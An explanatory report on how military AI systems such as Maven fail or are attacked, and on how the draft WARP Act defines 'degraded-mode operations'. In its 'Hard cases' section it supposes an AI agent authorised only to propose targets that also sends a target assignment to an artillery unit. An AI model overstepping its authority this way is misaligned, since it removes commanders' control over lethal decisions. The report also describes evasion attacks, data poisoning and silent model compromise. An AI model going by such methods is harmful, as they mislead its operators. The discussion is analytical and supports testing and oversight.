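# Degraded-mode military operations: what the term covers when AI fails or is attacked, and what testing should cover

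## How armed forces use AI and how they test it

Degraded-mode operations are military operations that continue while AI systems, or the networks, data and computers they depend on, are unavailable, partly working, compromised or under attack. The term took this meaning from the WARP Act, a bill that reached the US Senate in June 2026. Soldiers have long had to plan for the loss of a radio or radar, but AI makes planning harder because it is now central to intelligence and targeting work and can give wrong answers while appearing to run normally.

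Most of the public evidence is American, and much of it comes from the US Department of Defense (DoD). An executive order, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (Federal Register, 2025), lets the department use "Department of War" as a secondary title. Its legal name remains the Department of Defense until Congress changes the law. The House of Representatives passed a bill to make that change in July 2026, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). This report uses DoD from here on, whichever name a document bears.

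### Weapons and decision-support tools

An AI-enabled system is a weapon, decision-support tool or other operational capability that contains or relies on AI. One such weapon is the Patriot air-defence system, which the US military deployed in the 1980s with an expert system, a program that applies rules from human specialists (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Patriot has an automatic mode that, once operators switch it on, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft.

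A decision-support tool gathers, ranks or summarises information, or proposes options, for a human who decides. The best-known is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the department. It shows analysts and commanders a live map, marks possible targets on it and suggests which aircraft or missile battery could strike them. If Maven's software misjudges a truck, a person can still reject its advice, provided they can tell that it is wrong, whereas Patriot in automatic mode may already have launched a missile at an aircraft that its software misjudged.

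In practice the gap between the two is narrower than this suggests. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define a military decision-support system by six functions, one of which is automating steps that carry out a decision, such as writing and sending target assignments to units. A person still makes the decision on Maven, but according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, that person can select a target, compare the available aircraft and order the strike without leaving the screen, so very little separates the decision from the strike.

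### From sensor to commander

When a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a road, the report passes through six components of Maven before a commander can act on it, and each can fail in a different way. CSIS pieced together this process from Palantir's documents, public demonstrations and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

The process starts with a sensor, here a camera, though radar, satellites and intercepted communications also feed the system. Cloud can block the camera, and a wooden decoy can fool it. A radio or satellite link then carries the video to a headquarters. An adversary can jam the link, or the video can arrive late, when the launcher may already have driven off.

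At the headquarters, the video enters a data store with other feeds and older records. Central Command (CENTCOM), the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024, by Manson's count, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal. The store depends on physical machines, which can be attacked. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the 2026 war (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). The data can also be out of date even when the store is undamaged.

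The next part is the model, which is what most people mean by "the AI". A computer-vision model, which has learned from example images to recognise objects, finds the launcher in the video and draws a yellow box around it. It may miss the launcher, or draw the box around a fuel tanker instead. Its results, including any mistakes, can then go to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which searches thousands of such detections for patterns over time and helps an analyst to interpret them.

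The display shows the result on a map, with a ranked list of aircraft that could reach the target and figures for time, distance and fuel. If the display stops updating, the frozen picture may look just like a live picture of a quiet road. Finally, a human analyst confirms the label and a commander chooses. People tend to accept what a machine proposes, a habit researchers call automation bias. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, who warned that approval of targets "could end up just being a mere formality".

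A US strike on 28 February 2026 shows how a fault in one part of the chain can pass through the rest. A cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that US intelligence maps still failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. It is unclear whether AI had any part in the strike, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. Either way, the sensors, links and weapon could all have worked as designed with the same result, because the record was wrong and nobody caught it.

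### Maven and the 2026 campaign against Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrow task of helping intelligence analysts review drone video. Stanley recalls that analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching it, and the project's engineers thought software could pick out the moments worth reviewing. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines work once spread across eight or nine systems on a single screen and requires far fewer people to do it. In late 2024, Palantir added Claude, Anthropic's large language model.

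The main evidence of how far reliance on AI has gone comes from Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (cited in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). *How the military is using AI in war* (CBS News) cites a source with direct knowledge who described a more modest role, in which Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports while people ran the targeting. Al-Monitor (2026) reported during the war that the department and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance.

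The published counts are firmer and come from the US government. Defense One (2026), drawing on fact sheets from Central Command (CENTCOM) and other statements by military units, reported more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April. Two days later the White House gave the same figure for the first 38 days, which works out to about 340 targets a day. That average fits a CSIS estimate, cited by Al-Monitor, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

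All of these figures count targets struck, not targets that software proposed, though commentators tend to confuse the two. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" in the first 24 hours. The official first-day figure supports only the number of targets struck, and the fact sheet of 6 April does not mention AI. At a briefing, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the opening attack as the product of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" (IANS, *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*), so many of the first day's targets were probably on a list before the war began.

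Officials do credit AI, but in general terms. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled" US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. "Enabled" could mean that the software found each target, or only that each target passed through it at some stage. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) describes a court filing from a month later in which he credited a different language model, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He wrote that it had helped US forces to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in the first four days. He did not explain how operators used Grok, and the filing supported the government's effort to defeat a lawsuit against a power plant that serves xAI's data centres. His claim also appears to conflict with a CBS News report during the war that Claude was the only large-scale AI system to have operated on the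 department's classified networks.

The record indicates that US targeting in the campaign ran largely through Maven, which used at least one language model. How much any model contributed is not public, and the counts do not establish that the campaign required AI. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that one could fight a war without AI but that it would be "less desirable".

Reliance has kept growing since. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, now use Maven, and the department is extending it to logistics, readiness and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Stanley put the number of users at over 50,000 in May. CSIS extrapolated its figure of roughly 80,000 from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. But fewer than half of the department's employees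 use AI, according to Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (2026). The headquarters that choose targets and plan operations seem to depend on it most.

The Defense One article quotes the department's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. A headquarters that loses a tool it added to its existing systems can carry on with the rest, but if the tool replaced those systems, somebody must have kept a fallback, meaning another system or a manual procedure that can take over.

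Armed forces also depend on the model's supplier. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The armed forces still used it in Iran after that because they could not remove it quickly. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", according to CSIS. By May the department had cleared eight AI vendors for its most highly classified networks, up from one, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

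### Agent Network

In Maven, according to CSIS, a person usually selects the target and asks for the options. Agent Network, which the Department of War announced on 25 June 2026 according to MeriTalk, would give more of that work to AI agents. An agent is a program built around an AI model that pursues an assigned goal through many steps, choosing its own sources and tools. According to the department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners in the work, which builds on Palantir's software for Maven.

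The release rules out autonomously selecting or striking targets and leaves every decision to commanders. As described, Agent Network is a decision-support tool, but it changes the chain from sensor to commander. When an agent picks its own sources, reports may take a different path from one day to the next, and a commander who sees three options cannot easily tell which feed the agent left out.

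The department also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but there is little evidence yet to judge that promise by. It had set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of seven priority AI projects, including Agent Network. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had made no statement on the projects' status.

### How the military tests

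*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three activities that are often all called "testing". Testing itself produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against criteria. Somebody, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system, weighing the evaluation against military need, cost and schedule. A system can therefore enter service with known faults because a commander needs it.

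Engineers carry out developmental testing while they are still building a system, to find faults and check that it meets its specification. They might run hours of stored video through a vehicle-recognition model, for example, and count the launchers it misses. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) extends this testing to how people and the system work together, including whether users trust it to the right degree, because design faults are cheaper to fix early.

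In operational testing, typical users try the system under realistic conditions to see whether it works for the mission. Here a targeting staff would use the vehicle-recognition tool in an exercise, with the usual time pressure and imperfect data. A model that passed every laboratory check can still do badly at this stage, for instance because analysts cannot keep up with the number of boxes it draws.

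Live-fire testing examines whether a system and its crew can withstand an attack (survivability) and whether a weapon does the damage it should (lethality). The name comes from shooting at real vehicles and aircraft. An attack on software may come through a network or the radio spectrum, so Manual 5000.101 on AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DoD, 2024) gives cyber survivability and electronic attack as examples.

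An AI system's behaviour, unlike a tank's or a radio's, comes from data, so DoD distinguishes several datasets by who may see them and when. Developers use training data to build the model, such as thousands of correctly labelled pictures of launchers and trucks. They use validation data, from the same population, to adjust its settings. Developers and testers share the test data, so that both measure the same thing when they evaluate the finished model.

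Independent test data are the stricter check. They share no items with the other collections, and the developers never receive them. If developers can see the test data, they can tune the model to them, perhaps without meaning to, and the score will then overstate how well the model performs in a new desert or on a new camouflage pattern. The data must also represent real operations, include kinds of example that were absent from training, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. The manual mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, as the vehicle recogniser does, and currently excludes generative AI such as Claude and Grok.

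## What counts as a degraded-mode operation

A team that wants to test how a headquarters copes when Maven fails must first decide what counts as failure. A dead server counts, a model that has mislabelled one truck probably doesn't, and a tool that the staff have stopped trusting might. Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, offered a definition on 4 June 2026 in the U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), or WARP Act. The definition covers any military operation that takes place while AI or its "supporting infrastructure" is "unavailable, partially functional, compromised, or under adversarial attack".

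The bill is mainly about people's skills. It would require the Secretary of Defense to start assessing by August 2027 how AI affects the skills that military personnel need to keep. In the release from Senator Kelly's office, *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, Cotton said that America's advantage would depend on using AI as much as possible and on "whether we can adapt and execute when AI systems fail". The full term "degraded-mode operations" appears only in the bill's list of definitions, though related phrases such as "degraded-mode performance" appear elsewhere. The definition is loose in places, probably because the senators wrote it to support a study.

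### Where the bill stands

The WARP Act is not law. The Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee, and parts of it have since moved into the annual defence policy bill. The committee reported its version of that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on 15 June. Senator Kelly's office says that this version "codifies key provisions" of the WARP Act, and section 1649 has the same heading as the WARP Act's main section. The shared heading does not establish that the definition was included, and the office's summary mentions only the skills assessment, so anyone who relies on the definition should cite the original bill, S. 4683.

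The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A week earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its version, voting 50 to 46 on a motion that needed 60 votes. MeriTalk reported that Democrats opposed it, and that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the military action against Iran and the bill's overall cost. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists a new motion to take up the bill on 27 July.

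On 17 November, after the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, and called its future uncertain. Some delay is normal, as the Congressional Research Service calculates that since the 1970s these acts have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year starts on 1 October, or in mid-November. But this Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, including the WARP Act. The definition is not binding unless Congress enacts it.

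### What the definition covers

The definition applies to operations, so a machine failure alone does not meet it. If a vehicle-recognition model crashes overnight in a laboratory, the term does not apply because nobody is conducting an operation. If the model crashes while a headquarters is choosing targets, the term covers the work of everyone on that mission, including the analysts who go back to watching video and the commander who has to decide with less information. The term applies regardless of how well the work goes. If two headquarters lost the same tool, both would be conducting degraded-mode operations, even if one was barely affected because it had kept its older systems running.

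On a sensible reading, an operation counts as degraded-mode only if the force would otherwise have relied on the AI, because "degraded" implies a decline from something. The senators' wording leaves out this condition. Read literally, it covers any military operation conducted when AI systems are unavailable, including a patrol by infantry who never had an AI tool.

The WARP Act takes its definition of "artificial intelligence system" from the defence act for fiscal year 2019. That definition covers software that learns from data and software that solves tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, so Patriot's expert system from the 1980s arguably qualifies. The bill has a separate term, "AI-enabled system", for the whole weapon or tool, but its definition of degraded-mode operations does not use that term. If the motor on a Patriot launcher seizes while the software keeps tracking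 aircraft correctly, that is therefore an ordinary breakdown rather than a degraded-mode operation.

Kelly and Cotton did not define "supporting infrastructure". A workable reading covers whatever the AI needs to produce and deliver its output: networks, computers, sensors, data feeds, satellite navigation and vendor services. A headquarters can lose a tool because a drone burns out a commercial data centre hundreds of miles away, or because of a contract dispute. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the model had not changed, but a staff that lost it without a replacement would have been no better off than one whose server had failed.

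Each of the four states can apply to the AI or to its infrastructure, which gives eight basic situations. The examples here are hypothetical.

| State | In the AI system | In the supporting infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | The vehicle-recognition model crashes and will not restart | The satellite link to the headquarters goes dead |
| Partially functional | The model still finds tanks but misses most launchers | One of several video feeds arrives twenty minutes late |
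| Compromised | An adversary has altered the model so that it ignores one type of launcher | An adversary has inserted false records into the data store |
| Under adversarial attack | An adversary paints vehicles with a pattern that confuses the model | An adversary is jamming the drone's radio link |

The states can overlap. Suppose an adversary breaks into the data store, deletes half the records on mobile launchers and starts on the rest. The store is compromised, partially functional and under attack at the same time. If administrators then take it offline to clean it, it is also unavailable. Any one of these states is enough to meet the definition, but the overlap makes incidents harder to count. The House's defence bill would create a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk. If the programme allowed only one label per incident,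 the total for each state would depend on which label was chosen when several applied.

Unlike the other phrases, "under adversarial attack" describes what an enemy is doing, and a system can be under attack and still perform perfectly. The phrase can be read two ways. Machine-learning researchers use "adversarial attack" for an input crafted to make a model err, such as the painted pattern in the table. In ordinary military English it would mean any attack by an adversary, including one with a jammer or a missile. The wider reading fits better, since the phrase also applies to infrastructure, and an input crafted to fool a model would not work on a power supply.

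### Terms that sound similar

Military planners already use the abbreviation DDIL, for denied, degraded, intermittent or limited communications, to describe the state of a network. A poor link does not put a headquarters in degraded-mode operations if its AI still runs well on a local computer. An adversary can also alter a model so that it gives wrong answers while the link works normally. The two conditions often coincide, because a tool like Maven draws data from many places and loses access to that data when a link is cut. But an exercise that only cuts the network rehearses only one cause of degraded-mode operations. One clause of the WARP Act lists "degraded-mode, denied, or contested operational environments", which suggests that its drafters also saw a difference.

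To an engineer, a degraded mode is something that designers build into a machine. In many cars, for example, the engine computer limits the engine's power when it detects a faulty sensor, so that the driver can still reach a garage. The designers have tested this mode and usually given it a warning light. Degraded-mode operations include the use of such modes, but they also include operations that continue after failures nobody designed for. A targeting tool with no built-in degraded mode may lose half of its functions and leave its users to carry on an operation without them.

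Graceful degradation means that a system's performance falls gradually and predictably as conditions worsen, instead of collapsing. For example, a model would degrade gracefully if it found 90 out of 100 launchers in clear air, 80 in haze and 65 in thick dust, but not if it dropped from 90 to 10 at the first sign of dust. Users of either model can end up in degraded-mode operations. Gradual decline is usually easier to plan for, but there may be no moment when users obviously ought to stop relying on the tool.

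Ordinary error is harder to distinguish from degradation, because every recognition model makes mistakes. If testers have established that a model misses about ten launchers in a hundred in clear desert weather, and it misses ten in a hundred during an operation in the same conditions, it is performing as expected. Those misses may lead to deaths, but they are not degradation, and the staff should have planned for them. Whether an operation is degraded depends on whether the system still performs as required within its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which somebody has shown that it can.

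### The missing baseline

That answer assumes that somebody has written down what the system is required to do. It is also open to the objection that no military system ever works perfectly. At any time, some sensor is dirty, some feed is late, and a model trained on last year's pictures is a little behind the enemy's latest camouflage. A critic could conclude that AI is always "partially functional", and that the term "degraded-mode operations" therefore covers every operation that uses it.

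The best reply is that whether a system is fully or partially functional depends on what it is required to do. A truck with a scratched door is imperfect, but it still does everything its drivers need. If a recognition model is required to find 85 launchers in 100, a model that finds 90 is functional and one that finds 60 is partially functional. This reply works well for a tool with a narrow job and a written specification. The objection is still fairly strong for tools such as a large language model that summarises intelligence reports, because it is hard to put a number on the quality of a summary. A summary could leave out the one report that mattered and still read well.

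The bill also sets no baseline from which to measure a decline in the AI's performance and no threshold at which degradation begins. It does require researchers to measure the "task performance and cognitive capabilities" of personnel before they start to use AI, but it requires no equivalent baseline for the AI. Suppose a model finds 78 launchers out of 100 in a joint exercise. If the Army's threshold is 80 and the Air Force's is 70, the Army will record a degraded-mode operation and the Air Force a normal one. Anyone who later pooled their records to see how people perform when the AI is degraded would be combining records that define degradation differently.

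A single statutory threshold for degraded-mode operation would be worse than none, because the right threshold depends on the mission and Congress cannot write one for every mission. Missing 20 trucks out of 100 is a nuisance when a logistics officer is counting vehicles in a depot, but missing 20 incoming missiles out of 100 is a catastrophe. Little also depends on the legal definition, since the bill would require an assessment, reports and briefings, and no unit would lose a weapon or a budget if the line were drawn in the wrong place.

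Both answers are reasonable defences of the bill, but they leave the people who run tests and exercises to set the baseline and the threshold for each system. Those people would have to set both in advance, because a threshold chosen afterwards could make almost any result look normal.

### Hard cases

Evasion is an attack that changes a working model's input so that it gives a wrong answer. For example, if a model labels a wooden decoy as a launcher, an adversary probably built the decoy to cause that mistake. The operation counts as degraded-mode because the AI is under attack, even though the model works exactly as it did in testing and an engineer who inspected the software would find nothing wrong with it. Armies have used decoys against human observers for centuries, so not every decoy should be called an attack on AI. The term applies when the operation relies on the AI to tell the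 decoy from the real thing.

Outdated data can also cause a false answer without enemy action. For example, a model that was working properly but used the outdated maps of Minab would have given a wrong answer. The data feed is supporting infrastructure, so the definition would cover this case as partial function, provided that somebody had set a standard for how current the maps had to be.

Suppose an adversary floods a headquarters' network with junk traffic, and the filters block all of it, so every output is the same as it would have been without the attack. Under the definition, this is still a degraded-mode operation because the infrastructure is under attack. That seems odd, and since adversaries constantly probe military networks, a strict reading might leave no operation in its normal mode. But the staff cannot know during the attack that it will change nothing. They may have to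 check results by hand or cut a connection as a precaution, and both take time from the mission. A reasonable compromise is to count only attacks on systems the operation is using, and to record their effect on performance separately, even when it is zero.

AI agents raise a case that the drafters may not have considered. Suppose a commander authorises an agent only to propose targets, but the agent also sends a target assignment to an artillery unit. The agent is available, its proposals are accurate, and no adversary has altered it or is attacking it. The only remaining term that could apply is "partially functional", and it applies only if the agent's required functions include staying within its authority.

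An agent that acts without approval has arguably failed, because it violates a stated requirement: the department's release on Agent Network leaves every decision to commanders. Yet legislators have tended to list such behaviour separately from failure. The WARP Act's companion, the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, would set up a database of problems with military AI. According to Senator Kelly's office, the database would track "system failures" and, as separate entries, "unintended behaviors" and "targeting actions inconsistent with commander intent". Section 1634 of the Senate's defence bill makes a similar distinction. It would require large AI contractors to report incidents that affect a model's "security, integrity, or availability", and it lists "unauthorized autonomous action" under another item.

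On balance, an agent that exceeds its authority falls within the definition only if its written requirements set the limits of that authority. An agent that oversteps those limits is then only partially functional, however good its proposals are. Much as with any other degraded tool, the staff must work out which of its outputs they can keep and how to go on without it.

The last case is a working tool that its crew have switched off because they do not trust it. It makes sense to count the tool as unavailable and to record that the crew switched it off. They now have to do by hand what they had planned to do with software, and the WARP Act is meant to protect the skills this takes. The bill's research provisions do, however, refer to AI systems that are "removed or unavailable", which suggests that the drafters did not regard a removed system as an unavailable one. If crews often switch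 off working tools, the department would want to know, because the fault may lie in their training. An operation that commanders planned without AI from the start is different, since nobody was relying on AI.

### Whether the operators know

Trusting a bad tool is a more dangerous mistake than the crew's distrust of a good one, and the WARP Act's definition does not cover it. Degradation is known when the operators know that the AI, or something it needs, is not working as it should, and unknown when they do not. Operators can respond very differently to the same fault depending on whether they know about it. If a tool's screen goes black, analysts turn to their fallback. If an altered model keeps drawing yellow boxes round the wrong trucks, they carry on, and the commander may approve a strike with full confidence. This is a silent failure, in which the system keeps giving output and the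 operator gets no sign that the output is worse.

Some degraded states are easier to notice than others. Unavailability is usually obvious, although a frozen map can be mistaken for a live one. A system that is only partly working may or may not give a warning. An adversary who has compromised a system normally wants to hide it. Jamming often causes an immediate loss of signal, while an adversarial pattern on the roof of a truck may look like dirt.

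Operators can also know that something is wrong without knowing what. If Central Command's staff learned that one of the many data sources behind Maven was false, but not which one, they would not know which targets to recheck.

A contractor may learn that a model has been compromised before the unit using it does. Section 1634 of the Senate's defence bill would give a large AI contractor up to 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Defense about an acute national security risk, such as a serious case of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from or draws on. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, US forces would strike roughly 1,000 targets in 72 hours. Once told, the Secretary would have to alert several offices, including the department's chief AI office and Cyber Command. The unit using the model is not on the list, although the Secretary could add it.

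In PACE planning, a unit lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency ways to do a task. The WARP Act describes it as a framework for use "when primary systems become unavailable". If a compromised system kept running, the unit would not switch to another method until somebody noticed the compromise.

A record of a degraded-mode operation therefore needs to include both the state of the AI and what the operators believed at the time. Suppose a headquarters learns at noon that its data store has contained false records since six in the morning. The store doesn't change at noon, but the staff can now switch to something else. They also have to recheck six hours of approved targets, and some of the strikes may already have taken place.

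## When the AI or its network is unavailable

Outright loss is the simplest of the four states, because the staff usually know at once that they need their fallback. How well they cope depends partly on how much warning the cause gives, which ranges from none to months, and on whether it disables one tool or every tool in the headquarters.

### Causes of an outage

The most familiar cause is a lost link. A jammer transmits noise on a radio's frequencies so that the receiver can't pick out the signal. An enemy can also cut a cable or destroy a satellite. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to presume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. Defence and AI companies helped fund his report, and US headquarters evidently stayed connected well enough to run Maven during the campaign against Iran. But the presumption still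 seems prudent, because an enemy with better jammers and anti-satellite weapons might break those connections.

If the model runs in a distant data centre, analysts lose access to it as soon as the link fails. If it runs on a computer in the headquarters, they keep the model but lose the incoming data, so its answers describe the battlefield as it was several hours earlier.

Satellite navigation is easier to jam than most links, because the signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Without them, a drone may be unable to work out its position, and a commander's map may stop showing where friendly units are. Many communications networks also take their timing from these satellites, so a jammer aimed at navigation can disrupt a radio network.

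An enemy can also destroy the computers, as Iran tried to do when it targeted commercial data centres in the Gulf. A cloud provider can move the work to another site if the customer has arranged for a copy there. Fewer sites can take over classified work because it can run only on approved machines.

Programmers often design software to halt when its inputs make no sense, and developers train language models to refuse certain requests. A refusal makes the model unavailable for that task, even though it still works for others. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, a federal appeals court found that restrictions in Claude had prevented it from performing tasks government users requested. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems.

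Finally, a vendor can withdraw a model or a government can forbid its use. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. An allied force that relied on either model could have lost access to it for 18 days, even with a spare server or a second satellite link.

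### The removal of Anthropic's models

The best-documented withdrawal so far is the Pentagon's removal of Claude. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline, which meant 27 August. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that two memos then pushed the date back. A memo of 6 March from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. A nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count and moved it to 29 September.

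The March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. This does not show that Claude controlled any of them. A model that summarises reports for missile-defence staff is in some sense part of a critical system, but losing it would not stop an interceptor from launching. How much work in these areas depended on Claude is not public.

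The same memo told officials to remove Claude from such critical systems first, as Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*. That order makes sense if the main danger is vendor interference with the model, but if it is an outage, the critical systems should come last, after engineers have tried the replacement on less important ones. The department allowed for exemptions beyond the six-month ramp-down.

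In mid-March the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). When a model is part of a larger platform such as Maven, engineers have to connect its replacement to the same data and check that instructions written for the old model work with the new one. Users then have to learn where the new model tends to go wrong. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed that "these things are not just plug and play" (quoted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

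Accounts differ on when the removal ended. In September, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A department official told the BBC in October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran. Both accounts could be partly true if Maven's main functions had moved and other uses had not.

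The replacements include OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own department's decision, and users can prefer a model that makes more mistakes. No published test compares the three on the work Maven's users do.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, went further and said that the change had had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Belfiore (2026) points out in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Sankar was speaking as a supplier to the US military and that his company's platform had contained Claude. Even if he is right, the case is weak evidence about the effects of a sudden outage. The department had more than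 seven months, kept Claude running for much of that time and brought in other models before it finished, while a headquarters that loses its model without warning has none of those advantages.

Another reason to use several suppliers, Michael said, is that any single model could fall behind its rivals. A force can also keep an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. The vendor cannot take those files back, but the force's own government can still ban their use.

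### Where the legal dispute stands

Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on one of the laws. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that the company had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

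On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training restrictions into Claude to be manipulation, whatever the company's motive. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its government model after deployment. The court relied instead on the company's control over training and its ability in theory to supply updates.

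The judges were therefore arguing partly about a kind of outage. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. Whichever judge is right about the law, a commander needs to know before a mission which requests a model will refuse, whoever supplies it.

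The ban still applies to the department and to contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

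### The drone boats that stopped

A system can also become unavailable without any action by an enemy, a vendor or a government. In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats rejected their inputs and sat idle in the water during a US Navy exercise off California, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* (Loizos, 2025). Sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life.

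Designers have good reasons to make a boat stop when its software cannot interpret its orders, because otherwise it may keep moving fast with nobody in control. But stopping is safe only if there is room around the boat. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) reports that in a separate Navy test off California that July, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it while officials were working on a software fix. Testers can reduce this danger by choosing open water, but a navy fighting in a narrow strait may not have that choice. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* quotes an account of a 2025 test in which support vessels towed the drones out because the plan was to keep their autonomy software off until they were far from shore.

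Anduril, the defence company whose systems were being tested, replied that tests exist to find failures. A fleet that stops off California does much less harm than one that stops under fire, and a company that never reported a failed test would probably be running easy tests. But the reply is adequate only if engineers find the cause, fix it and repeat the test under the same conditions. It also doesn't address the sailors' complaint, which was about the danger to people during the exercise.

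Sending extra boats may not protect a mission from a software failure. A commander who sends twelve boats may expect to lose one or two and finish the mission with the rest, but if all twelve run the same software and receive the same bad input, they can all stop at once.

### What an uncrewed weapon does when its link is lost

A boat can float while its crew ashore work out what is wrong, but an aircraft has to keep flying or come down. Its designers must therefore decide in advance what it will do when the link is lost. They have four main choices.

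An aircraft that loses its control link can return to base along a stored route. This saves the aircraft but depends on working navigation, and an enemy who jams the control link will often jam satellite navigation too. It can loiter, circling until the link comes back. Loitering suits a brief interruption, such as when a hill blocks the signal, but it burns fuel and gives air defences more time to fire. It can abort, for example by crashing into an empty area chosen before launch. Or it can continue the mission, as a cruise missile does when it flies to the coordinates of a bridge without further orders.

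Each choice also needs a time limit, which sets how long the system waits after losing contact before it acts. A drone that turns for home after two seconds will abandon its mission whenever a hill blocks the signal for longer than that. One that waits ten minutes may continue towards a target for several minutes after its operator first tries to call off the attack.

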